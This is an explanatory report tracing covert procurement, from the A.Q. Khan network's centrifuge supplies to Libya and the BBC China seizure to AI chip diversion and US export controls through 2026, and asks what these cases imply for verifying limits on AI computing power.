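# Tracing covert supply networks: from the A.Q. Khan network to AI chip diversion

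## Covert procurement and the controls it evades

Covert procurement is the purchase of controlled technology by a buyer that hides its identity, location or purpose from the seller and the seller's government. States use it when export controls, sanctions or a treaty prevent them from openly buying goods they cannot make well enough at home. Procurement intelligence is information, secret or public, about what a state or group is covertly buying, from whom, by what route and with what money. Spies, customs services, nuclear inspectors, manufacturers, banks and journalists all collect it.

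Most of the public evidence on how well this works comes from two sets of cases. The older set concerns the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose suppliers sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until the seizure of centrifuge parts aboard the ship BBC China in October 2003 helped expose them. The newer set concerns AI chips made by the US company Nvidia that reached China, or allegedly did, through third countries. Both bear on whether outsiders could tell from a state's purchases if it was complying with an AI arms control agreement that would limit computing power.

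### Why purchases give a program away

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at supersonic speed in a thin cylinder, the rotor, which turns in a vacuum. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, and pipes draw off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Each machine handles only a trickle of gas and enriches it only a little, so engineers connect many of them in cascades. They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Turning natural uranium into 25 kilograms of bomb-grade material, roughly one weapon's worth by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure, takes about 5,000 SWU. The better of the two main designs that Khan's network sold delivered around five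 SWU a year, so a bomb a year takes about a thousand such machines running continuously. Fuel for one large power reactor would take 20,000 machines or more.

AI computing needs many chips for a similar reason. An AI chip (also called an accelerator or GPU) is a processor built to do the multiplications inside a neural network, many thousands at a time. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. By outside estimates, training runs for the largest models of 2025 had reached 10^26 operations. A run of that size would take one H100 about 8,000 years at 40% of its rated speed. To finish in a hundred days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s. The chips usually travel in servers of eight. Each server draws about 10 kilowatts and needs fast networking and cooling.

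Few firms can supply either centrifuge parts or advanced AI chips. Centrifuge rotors require special steels, aluminium alloys or carbon fibre, and a centrifuge plant also needs vacuum pumps, precision bearings and frequency converters that hold motors at exact speeds. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them, and three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. A buyer who wants thousands of units has to approach one of these firms or someone who deals with them, and an investigator may be able to notice that approach.

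Centrifuge equipment and AI chips differ in how much a purchase reveals. Centrifuge equipment is mostly dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and weapons-related uses. The same pump may serve a food factory, so an investigator who finds the order still has to work out what it was for. A rack of H100s is clearly AI hardware, but the investigator still has to find out who will use it, where, and for what.

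### One order and its traces

Suppose a laboratory in a country under US export controls wants 800 H100s, in 100 servers, but cannot legally buy them. A broker finds it a trading company in a third country to serve as a front company, which appears to be an ordinary buyer but acts for a hidden one. The trading company has an address, a website and a director listed in the local company register. Its beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls it, may not be named anywhere.

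The trading company sends a server distributor an order and a signed statement that the end user, the organisation that will use the goods, is a nearby data centre. The distributor now holds a first set of traces: the model, quantity, date, email address of whoever placed the order, and a statement that someone can later test. The distributor passes the order to the server maker, which buys the chips, assembles the machines and records the serial numbers of the servers and their main parts. The distributor's invoice records the price and delivery address.

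The laboratory rarely pays the distributor directly. It may send the money to a second company in another city, which wires it to the trading company as a "loan", and the trading company then pays the distributor. Each bank records the names of the payer and payee, the amount and the date. When the goods are for weapons, specialists call these payments, and the credit and banking services behind them, proliferation finance.

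A freight forwarder flies the crates to the third country. The exporter files a declaration, the airline issues a waybill, and the importing country's customs service records a tariff code, a weight, a declared value and a consignee, the party named to receive the goods, which can be a warehouse rather than the end user. A week later the crates leave again, perhaps declared as "computer parts" at a tenth of the value, and two more customs services record them. Moving goods through an intermediate country is called transshipment, and it is a lawful and ordinary part of trade. It becomes diversion when the goods go to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. While the crates are still moving, a government that knows about them can try to stop and seize them, which is called interdiction.

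Once the servers are running in the laboratory, the best remaining traces are physical. The machines still have their serial numbers, which may turn up in a repair request or a reseller's photograph. The declared data centre has an empty room, which officials or company auditors could discover in an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

No single party holds the whole record. The distributor knows the trading company but not the laboratory, the bank sees the payments but not the goods, and the customs officer at the second border has no copy of the original order. Investigators connect these partial records through details that appear on both sides of the front company, such as a serial number, a shared director, a telephone number, or a weight that matches to the kilogram. These details vary in reliability. A customs entry is only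 a declaration, often made by the party with the most reason to lie. A serial number read off a machine and matched to the maker's file is much harder to explain away, though it shows only where the machine went, not who arranged for it to go there.

### US chip controls from October 2022 to mid-2026

Whether the imaginary order breaks the law depends on its date, because US export controls have changed almost every year since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

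The first broad controls, dating from 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The test for a chip combined its performance with the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap and made total processing performance (TPP) the main measure. TPP multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 that is about 990 × 16, or 15,800, against a main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400.

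Under the 2023 rule, foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence for advanced chips since 17 November 2023, wherever they operate. BIS confirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the list, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS set out its most ambitious attempt at controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured destinations, and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced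 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The US then loosened its controls on one class of chip. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, to approved customers in China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS now reviews applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, whereas before it presumed it would refuse them. The presence of an H200 in a Chinese data centre is therefore no longer enough to show a violation. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, interprets the easier review as tied to a 25% tariff that the chips incur when they first enter the United States. If that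 reading is right, a lawful H200 in China should have both a licence and a record of entry through US customs.

Foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List may not receive controlled US goods without a licence, but a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name as a front. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies. It soon suspended this affiliates rule for a year as part of the trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), and *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the suspension was extended to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, an investigator may trace a front company to a listed owner without finding an Entity List violation, although the chip rules based on headquarters may still cover the sale.

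### The rule of 16 November 2026

None of this clearly stopped a Chinese company from renting remote access to chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm publication, describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in somebody else's data centre without receiving the chips. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that such rentals supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

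On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It has been in force since its publication on 19 November, while the agency accepts comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

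Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS judges to "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". They do not need one if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. Investigations already under way in Southeast Asia include one into the Singapore company Megaspeed, over what MeriTalk describes as suspected diversion.

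Another part applies worldwide and concerns who uses the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China). At 15,800 TPP per H100, the threshold equals about 760 chips; The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750 H100s or H200s. For Nvidia's newer B200s, it is about 330. BIS adds up "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several sites that function as one pool. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

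The control applies to chips already installed abroad. Operators that were serving such customers above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Exporters must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's failure to supply this information is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

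For tracing, this paperwork may matter more than the threshold. Rental moves no hardware across a border, so it produces no customs entry, and the chips and their serial numbers stay where the buyer declared them. The useful traces are contracts, customer accounts and payments, most of them held by private companies abroad. The rule gives exporters a reason to ask for some of that information before anything goes wrong. The answers may not be honest, however, and according to Mint's report, the effect depends on how strictly Washington enforces the policy.

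Lawyers also dispute what the old rules meant. In the preamble, BIS maintains that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" from China always covered a data centre that rented more than half its computing power to such an entity. Yet BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, and WilmerHale notes that it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. That seems fair, so a documented rental from, say, 2025 is good evidence of who used the chips but much weaker evidence of an offence.

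### Export-control cases as a proxy for verification

A compute limit would be a cap, set by agreement or rule, on the AI computing power that a state or organisation may hold or use. Since any real stock mixes many chip models, negotiators would need a common unit. They might add up the chips' total processing performance (TPP), or count H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power as the whole stock. No international compute limit is in force, so no inspectorate has verified one. Export-control cases are the nearest proxy, because investigators there also have to establish which chips exist, where they are and who is using them.

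The proxy is imperfect in both directions. A prosecutor can win a smuggling case by proving what happened to particular shipments, perhaps a hundred servers, whereas a limit would apply to the total, including chips made domestically, chips bought before the controls and H200s sold to China under licence. Export-enforcement officers have no interest in those H200s once the approved customer has them. Even the 12 million TPP threshold does not cap a country's total computing power, because it applies to each data centre or linked group separately, and Chinese companies could rent just under that amount from each of many unconnected ones.

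States that signed a limit on chips could agree to declare them and admit inspectors. China has accepted no such duty under the US rules, so export investigators must try to count its purchases largely from outside the country. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that China's Commerce Ministry has called the November restrictions a breach of understandings between the US and Chinese presidents.

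## How the Khan network supplied Libya's centrifuge program

Khan first built his network to supply Pakistan's centrifuge program. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Pakistan wanted its own bomb, but its industry could not make centrifuges without foreign parts, tools and advice. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) reports that Khan based the program on sensitive information he stole or otherwise acquired in Europe and relied on European businessmen for supplies.

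As Pakistan replaced its first production centrifuge, the P-1, with the faster P-2, Khan had old machines to sell, and his suppliers wanted more business. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, while the P-2's is made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that is hard to obtain. Khan could use the same traders, shippers and cover stories that had brought goods into Pakistan to send goods elsewhere.

Iran became the first major customer in 1987. In 1994 or 1995, Khan asked Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, to send Iran two containers of used centrifuges. Tahir later said the Iranians paid about $3 million for them. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), Albright and Hinderstein estimated these first exports at 500 P-1 centrifuges, enough to produce about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. They thought North Korea had received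 at least designs, a few sample centrifuges and lists of suppliers. At the time, North Korea denied having a centrifuge program, but it showed one to visiting American scientists in 2010.

### Libya's order

Libya bought far more, and investigators also know far more about its purchases because it renounced its weapons program in December 2003 and opened its sites. The fullest account of the people and companies is the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (20 February 2004). It rests largely on the questioning of Tahir, who had reasons to play down his own part and knew some things only because Khan had told him. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, had better evidence on the goods because its inspectors examined the equipment, took samples, read shipping documents and interviewed Libyans and members of the network.

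The two accounts differ on when the dealings began. Tahir recalled that Libya approached Khan in 1997 and that the two sides met in Istanbul. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan had offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but the Libyans thought it beyond their means. The two sides agreed a deal for P-1 technology in 1991. A UN embargo followed a year later, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Libya omitted all this from the history it gave inspectors in December 2003. The IAEA learned of it from network members in early 2007, after inspectors had had free access to the country for three years. Libya supplied a fuller version only after that, explaining that it had lost many of its records in reorganisations.

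The later purchases are better documented. The table combines the 2008 findings with those in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (May 2004). The IAEA refers to the two centrifuge types by their Libyan names, L-1 and L-2.

| Item | Ordered or discussed | Received by December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | 20 complete machines and components for 200 more | 20 machines and components for 200 more, from 1997 |
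| P-2 centrifuges | 5,000, later raised to 10,000 | Two samples in 2000; many components from December 2002, but no rotating parts for the main order |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes |
| Supporting equipment for 10,000 P-2s | Feed and withdrawal stations, piping, vacuum equipment and drive systems | Incomplete; Libyan engineers studied a full set in another African country |
| Machine workshop | Tools for making centrifuge parts | Acquired in late 2001 |
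| Nuclear weapon design | Documents and drawings | Late 2001 or early 2002 |

Ten thousand P-2 centrifuges, at about five SWU a year each, could have enriched enough uranium for roughly ten bombs a year. The weapon documents appeared to describe a Chinese warhead of about 500 kilograms, and Albright and Hinderstein report that the drawings covered 95 to 97% of the design. The commonly cited price for the entire deal, $100 million over ten years, comes from the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* (2004). Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency published no total in its 2008 report.

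Some press accounts made the deliveries sound more advanced than they were. Laboratory tests described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) showed that two of the three uranium hexafluoride cylinders held natural uranium and the third held depleted uranium, which contains even less uranium-235. The Malaysian police had described the material as "enriched uranium", and *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (Bonner, Smith and colleagues, 2004), in the New York Times, reported that it was partly enriched. Libya also received crates of centrifuge parts that nobody could have assembled into a working machine, although the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported that it began taking delivery of about 10,000 advanced centrifuges in 2002.

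The IAEA could count what Libya had more easily than it could rule out further supplies. It weighed and sampled the cylinders, but relied on interviews to check that no others had come through the network. It therefore called Libya's statement "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it cannot confirm a claim but has no credible information against it. Inspectors checking a compute limit would have the same problem, because a state's compliance would depend on it having no more chips elsewhere.

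### Who made what

The network moved production outside Pakistan to fill the P-2 order. Each P-2 has about a hundred different components, so Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the order required around a million parts. The brokers divided production among workshops in Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

The best known is Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), in Shah Alam, Malaysia. It had about 30 permanent staff and belonged to an oil-services group. In 2001 Tahir offered it a single order worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time), which he presented as petroleum and gas work. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium tube and bar from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals company. Its machinists made the metal into 14 types of component, according to the factory's records, though the police elsewhere give 12. SCOPE sent the components to Dubai in four consignments between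 December 2002 and August 2003.

In October 2003, authorities seized five containers from the BBC China that held part of this output. The police list totals about 25,400 pieces, including 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. If a centrifuge takes one of each, the shipment was meant for about 2,200 machines. It contained no rotors or motors. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that SCOPE made 15% of the components destined for Libya, all of them stationary, so the Los Angeles Times overstated the Malaysian operation's role by saying it "manufactured centrifuges".

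Tahir placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, at SCOPE as a full-time consultant from April 2002. Urs's father, Friedrich, who according to the police had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, helped to buy the factory's machine tools. More tools came through a company owned by Urs's brother Marco. The police also allege that Friedrich prepared safety valves and other parts for Libya. They say he held no stock himself but arranged for European companies to make many of the parts and send them to Dubai.

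The family's less tangible help may have been harder to trace, since drawings on a compact disk can be delivered without a freight forwarder. Swiss federal prosecutors later won a case against three family members. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (Albright, 2023) uses the court records to describe the extensive technical data and training provided to the Libyan program. Albright judges this assistance "all but invisible to authorities" until Libya gave the program up.

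Workshops in Turkey imported subcomponents, mostly from Europe, and assembled centrifuge motors, power supplies and ring magnets. Tahir told the police that two Turkish suppliers had also sent castings, a dynamo, electrical cabinets and voltage regulators to Libya through Dubai.

South African engineers built the system that would feed uranium hexafluoride into the centrifuges and collect the enriched gas. At a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, who ran an engineering consultancy near Johannesburg, whether he could supply some pipework. Wisser took the job to Johan Meyer, the owner of Tradefin, and earned a $1 million commission. Over three years, Meyer's men built a two-storey structure of pipes, pumps and valves. They tested it, took it apart and packed it into 11 freight containers in the order the customer would need to open them. The system weighed 200 tons, and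 a South African official valued it at about $33 million.

The Los Angeles Times reported that this system would have served 1,000 centrifuges. The IAEA, however, recorded that Libyan engineers had studied supporting equipment for 10,000 in "another African country", almost certainly the same plant. The published accounts do not explain the difference.

Nobody had yet managed to supply the rotors. Tradefin was supposed to make them as well, and in late 2000 it received a special lathe from the Dubai company Gulf Technical Industries. But it could not get the right steel in South Africa, and it sent the lathe back in December 2001. US authorities later found the lathe in Libya.

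By then Libya was setting up its own workshop, Project Machine Shop 1001, with machine tools from Spain and Italy. Albright and Hinderstein believe the network first planned the workshop to make spare and additional centrifuges, and that it might then have had to make whatever the network could not. Libya had also acquired a large stock of maraging steel, so the workshop would probably have made rotors. Tahir told the police that Peter Griffin, the British businessman who set up Gulf Technical Industries, had drawn up the plans, supplied a lathe and a furnace, and sent Libyan technicians to Spain for training. Griffin and his son Paul, who took over the company, have both denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

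### Dubai and the false paperwork

Most of the equipment found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of it more than once. The free trade zone there imposed few meaningful controls. A workshop would ship its goods to a Dubai company under a false end-user certificate, and someone there would repackage the goods and send them on to Libya. As a result, the workshop's records showed a buyer in Dubai, and the shipping papers for the onward trip showed a sender in Dubai.

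SCOPE's records show that all four consignments went to Aryash Trading Company. An earlier delivery note, from August 2002, is made out to Gulf Technical Industries, but Urs Tinner had the goods sent to a third Dubai company, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The police found no document connecting SCOPE with an export to Libya. An auditor with full access to the company could have learned only that it sold aluminium parts to traders in Dubai.

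The parts aboard the BBC China were carelessly disguised. They were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, which tied the cargo to the factory regardless of the shipping papers. False labels worked better for some uranium compounds that Libya bought in 2002 as laboratory standards. Most of the bottles were labeled as non-nuclear chemicals, and when the IAEA asked the country where the supplier claimed to be located, officials there said the labels were fake. Six years after the purchase, inspectors still did not know where the material came from.

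### What the suppliers knew

Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2004 that SCOPE admitted making the parts but said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industries. The Malaysian police accepted this explanation, but they had a stake in the matter and wrote several paragraphs arguing that neither Malaysia nor SCOPE had broken any law. According to Dawn's *N-trading*, John Bolton, then a senior US State Department official, also appeared to accept the explanation, though he was calming a Malaysian protest at the time.

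Urs Tinner's behaviour is somewhat better evidence that the staff did not know about the plan. SCOPE staff told the police that he took back his drawings whenever a component was finished, citing trade secrets, and erased technical files from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his personnel file. Taking back drawings during production makes most sense if he was keeping the plan from the staff, though he may have been hiding evidence from future investigators. Marco Tinner said in a statement that his brother did not know at the time who the end user was or what the goods were for. The police believed that only Tahir and Urs Tinner knew about the arrangements for Libya.

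Almost nobody involved in South Africa believed the cover story. Tahir told Wisser that the pipework was for an Emirati refinery. Wisser admitted to police that he had found this hard to believe but had not pursued it. He and his colleague Daniel Geiges later maintained that they had thought it was for a water purification plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Libya* (2010), a list of source documents, includes the September 2007 plea agreement in their case. Meyer, who had worked in South Africa's own enrichment program, admitted in a sworn statement that he knew he was building equipment for a nuclear plant. His lawyer said he did not know it was for Libya.

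Many suppliers between these cases were ordinary businesses filling ordinary orders. The aluminium that SCOPE bought was not a controlled material, and some of the finished components resembled parts for oil drilling or water treatment. Malaysia's nuclear licensing experts could not positively identify the seized pieces from photographs, even though an investigation was already under way. They said they would need to see a significant portion of the full assembly, which neither SCOPE nor the metal dealer had. Tradefin's system was much easier to recognise, though Tahir was paying Meyer, the man best able to recognise it, to build it. It stood in an open area of the factory where any visitor could see it.

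The network used companies in countries both inside and outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. Malaysia was outside the group, and its law did not cover the parts that SCOPE made. South Africa and Turkey were members. Their membership helped the network in some ways because, as Albright and Hinderstein point out, companies there could obtain goods from other member countries with almost no checks on the end use.

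Unlike the machinists, the brokers had to know what the parts were for. Someone had to get Malaysian casings and Turkish motors to the same customer for use in one machine, and for the Libyan order this was mainly Tahir. He went to the meetings with the Libyans, brought in SCOPE, placed Tinner there, commissioned the pipework and dispatched the containers on the BBC China. He told the police that the network was loose and had no head or deputy head, which may be true of the Europeans but also understated his own role. Among other precautions, he refused to meet Meyer and passed messages through Wisser. These protected him if a supplier talked, but not if an intelligence agency had a source close to him or could follow the freight in and out of Dubai, since neither method required the agency to recognise any parts.

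Even so, catching Tahir did not expose everything. He told the Malaysian police that Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer living in Switzerland, had tried and failed to get pipes in South Africa for the Libyan workshop. About six months after the Malaysian police published this, South African police found the 11 packed containers at Tradefin. Tahir may have been concealing the plant, or he may have meant other pipes, perhaps steel tubes for the rotors. Investigators had traced Tradefin from the other end of the supply chain, using the lathe in Libya and import and export records.

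## How intelligence agencies penetrated the network and stopped the BBC China

American and British intelligence officers had been infiltrating the network for years before anyone searched Tradefin. They recruited people in it, followed its leading members and tracked its freight. By October 2003, they knew enough to identify one merchant ship in the Mediterranean, the BBC China.

Almost everything the public knows about this operation comes from the governments that ran it. They described it in 2004, when they badly needed a success and critics were attacking them over Iraqi weapons that nobody had found. CIA director George Tenet told part of the story that February in a speech that mostly defended his agency's work on Iraq. In June James Pavitt, the retiring head of the CIA's clandestine service, added some details in *Remarks by Deputy Director for Operations James L. Pavitt* (2004).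 The best check on both accounts is *Case Study: Libya* (2005), by the presidential commission on weapons intelligence usually called the WMD Commission. The commission compared secret assessments from before Libya disarmed with what inspectors found there, but for the operation itself it relied heavily on interviews with CIA officials.

### Inside the network

During the 1990s, British intelligence picked up only intermittent signs that Khan was discussing sales of nuclear technology to other countries. Pavitt called the CIA's effort a "decade long operation". If it began in the mid-1990s, as that suggests, it took years to produce much about Libya. According to the WMD Commission, US intelligence knew by 2000 that the network was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. In April 2000, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses intelligence for ministers, had an incomplete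 picture of enrichment equipment going to at least one customer in the Middle East. It thought the customer was Libya and had evidence linking the trade to Khan. By September it had noticed that the network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large centrifuge cascades.

Officials have described their methods only in general terms. Pavitt mentioned million-dollar offers to potential recruits and "covert entries", meaning secret searches of premises. In a speech on 11 February 2004, President Bush said that operatives had monitored the travel of Khan and his senior associates, shadowed members of the network and recorded their conversations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. In these accounts, neither man names a recruit or explains which method led to which discovery.

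The agencies needed several methods because each gives incomplete information. Satellite images can track a ship but not show what is in its crates. A recruit in a workshop may know what is in a crate but not who ordered it, since Khan's brokers told their suppliers as little as they could. A recorded call between two brokers may identify the customer but not the ship. The British also learned which banks and shipping companies the network used, and they agreed early that everyone working on Khan would share their intelligence, however sensitive the source. They also had a lucky breakthrough, which the British government has not explained.

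By March 2002 the JIC had connected much of this intelligence. Khan had moved his base out of Pakistan, was running the network through associates in Dubai, including Tahir, and had production facilities in Malaysia. Four months later the committee concluded that the network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons program. US intelligence also discovered that Khan's people had supplied Libya with a weapon design. The WMD Commission credits this discovery to what Tenet had called "operational daring" but keeps the details secret.

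Both governments held back because they wanted to find out what Khan was supplying to other countries, and a raid would have ended the flow of information. The delay let some equipment through. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, sent its first consignment to Dubai in December 2002, nine months after the JIC had written about production in Malaysia. In January 2003 the committee was becoming particularly worried about how much progress Libya might make with Khan's help. The British government now judged it too dangerous to let Khan continue.

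### From Malaysia to Taranto

According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which reposts a press article, the CIA had already penetrated SCOPE when a ship in Malaysia took on five containers of centrifuge parts in August 2003. Spy satellites tracked the shipment to Dubai, where someone relabelled the goods "used machinery" and transferred them to the BBC China, a German-owned freighter. The order to act came as the freighter headed through the Suez Canal, bound for Libya.

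Boarding a foreign merchant ship on the high seas generally requires the consent of its flag state. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that the Americans and British took the easier course of informing the German authorities, after which the shipping company was contacted and a US Navy vessel escorted the BBC China to Taranto, in southern Italy. There the Italian authorities could deal with the ship under their own law, and by 4 October they had the five containers.

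The centrifuge parts did not appear on the ship's manifest, the carrier's cargo list. A customs officer relying on the papers would have had no particular reason to open those containers, so the searchers had to know in advance what they were looking for. In November, the American and British governments took their findings to Malaysia and asked the authorities there to investigate SCOPE.

Published accounts differ on how the agencies learned of the shipment. OODA Loop describes the loading in Malaysia as the break in the case, and the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* traces the seizure to the CIA's penetration of the Malaysian company. DW reports that agents had learned the ship would leave a Persian Gulf state with parts for Libya, which suggests a source in Dubai or in the shipping business. The WMD Commission credits a variety of collection methods but declines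 to describe them. Urs Tinner, the Swiss consultant at SCOPE, said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence. His claim would fit with a source inside the factory, but Swiss prosecutors were investigating him at the time, and he had good reason to present himself as an informant.

These accounts may all describe parts of one operation. An informant at SCOPE could have reported what was in the crates and when they left, but the factory's paperwork ended with a trading company in Dubai. A satellite cannot reliably follow a container through a warehouse. To know that the goods would continue on the BBC China, the agencies probably needed a source close to Tahir, who dispatched them, or access to freight bookings.

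The intelligence agencies also had about two months between the loading in Malaysia and the seizure in Italy. A broker can fly a hundred AI servers through a third country in a few days, which would leave investigators much less time to identify the right crates and persuade a foreign government to stop them.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

American officials presented the seizure as an early success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President Bush had announced in May 2003. Participating countries agree to use their existing laws and forces to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, the missiles that deliver them and related goods. The initiative has no treaty or headquarters. DW counted 16 participants, including Germany, and quoted a US spokesman saying the seizure demonstrated the initiative's value. The Wilson Center also describes the seizure as an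 action under the initiative. An independent British inquiry in 2004 described a carefully planned intelligence operation, carried out with the Germans and Italians, and did not mention the initiative in connection with the ship.

The label matters if the case is used as evidence that the initiative works. The initiative contributed little to the intelligence, since the agencies had been following Khan's network for years before the initiative existed. It may have made the final request easier, because Germany had recently joined and the initiative was meant for such situations. But Germany and Italy were already American allies with their own laws against this trade, and there is no published evidence that either would have refused a year earlier. The BBC China was also an unusually easy case, because the agencies had already identified the cargo, the owner could be reached, and a friendly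 port was close to the route.

### The shipment that reached Libya

The IAEA disclosed in a footnote to its May 2004 report that a container of P-2 centrifuge components had reached Libya in March, "having escaped the attention" of the authorities who had seized the BBC China. Libya told the agency that the container had arrived, and by the time of the report it had left the country again.

The footnote does not specify which ship carried the container. The Arms Control Association and the Mail & Guardian both say it was the BBC China, and the Mail & Guardian adds that the authorities released the ship, which sailed on to Libya with the parts still aboard. A Reuters report in the Business Recorder quotes an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation, who said that the components had been assembled in Turkey and had travelled through Dubai. They could still have been on the BBC China, because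 someone could have loaded them in Dubai along with the Malaysian parts. The dates are harder to explain, because Taranto is only a few days' sailing from Libya and the container arrived five months after the seizure. It may have been delayed along the way or come on another ship.

David Albright, quoted in Dawn's *West missed N-shipment for Libya from Turkey*, called the episode a "failure of export controls". His criticism applies most directly to the countries that let the parts leave. The intelligence agencies may have had no source in the Turkish workshops comparable to the one they reportedly had at SCOPE. If so, penetrating one supplier did not reveal what the others were doing. The Arms Control Association reports that Libya and foreign governments also had trouble accounting for Libya's nuclear equipment beyond this container.

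By March 2004 Libya had renounced its program and had good reason to report the container. A government still trying to build centrifuges would have kept quiet, and the parts might never have been found. The Americans and British didn't need to know about this shipment to confront Libya, because five containers were enough to prove that it was buying centrifuge parts, but they could not have worked out from those five how many others were on the way.

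### What the agencies believed and what inspectors found

When Libya disarmed, intelligence agencies had a rare chance to check their estimates against a country's actual stocks. The WMD Commission made the most thorough public comparison, covering the whole range of Libya's weapons programs. Yellowcake, in the first row of the table, is a concentrate made from uranium ore.

| Subject | US assessment before December 2003 | What emerged afterwards |
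|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake | Libya had acquired it from Niger in 1978 | Confirmed, though reporting may have slightly understated the amount |
| Centrifuge equipment and uranium hexafluoride | Libya was receiving both | Confirmed |
| First nuclear warhead | Possible as early as 2007 | An unrealistic date |
| Mustard agent, a chemical weapon | At most about 100 tonnes | About 24 tonnes |
| Aerial chemical bombs | About 1,000, of 250 kilograms each | More than 3,500 unfilled aerial munitions, some of them 250-kilogram bombs |
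| Biological weapons | At least a small research effort | Unconfirmed |

The agencies were most accurate about what Libya had bought through Khan, and they had also correctly identified key people in the nuclear program. British assessments were largely accurate too. The agencies did worse on chemical weapons, where they had no access comparable to their penetration of Khan's suppliers. Satellite imagery helped little because chemical plants have few distinctive features. Analysts were right that Libya had chemical weapons, but they estimated about four times as much mustard agent as Libya declared and far too few bombs. Such errors in quantity would matter most under a numerical limit.

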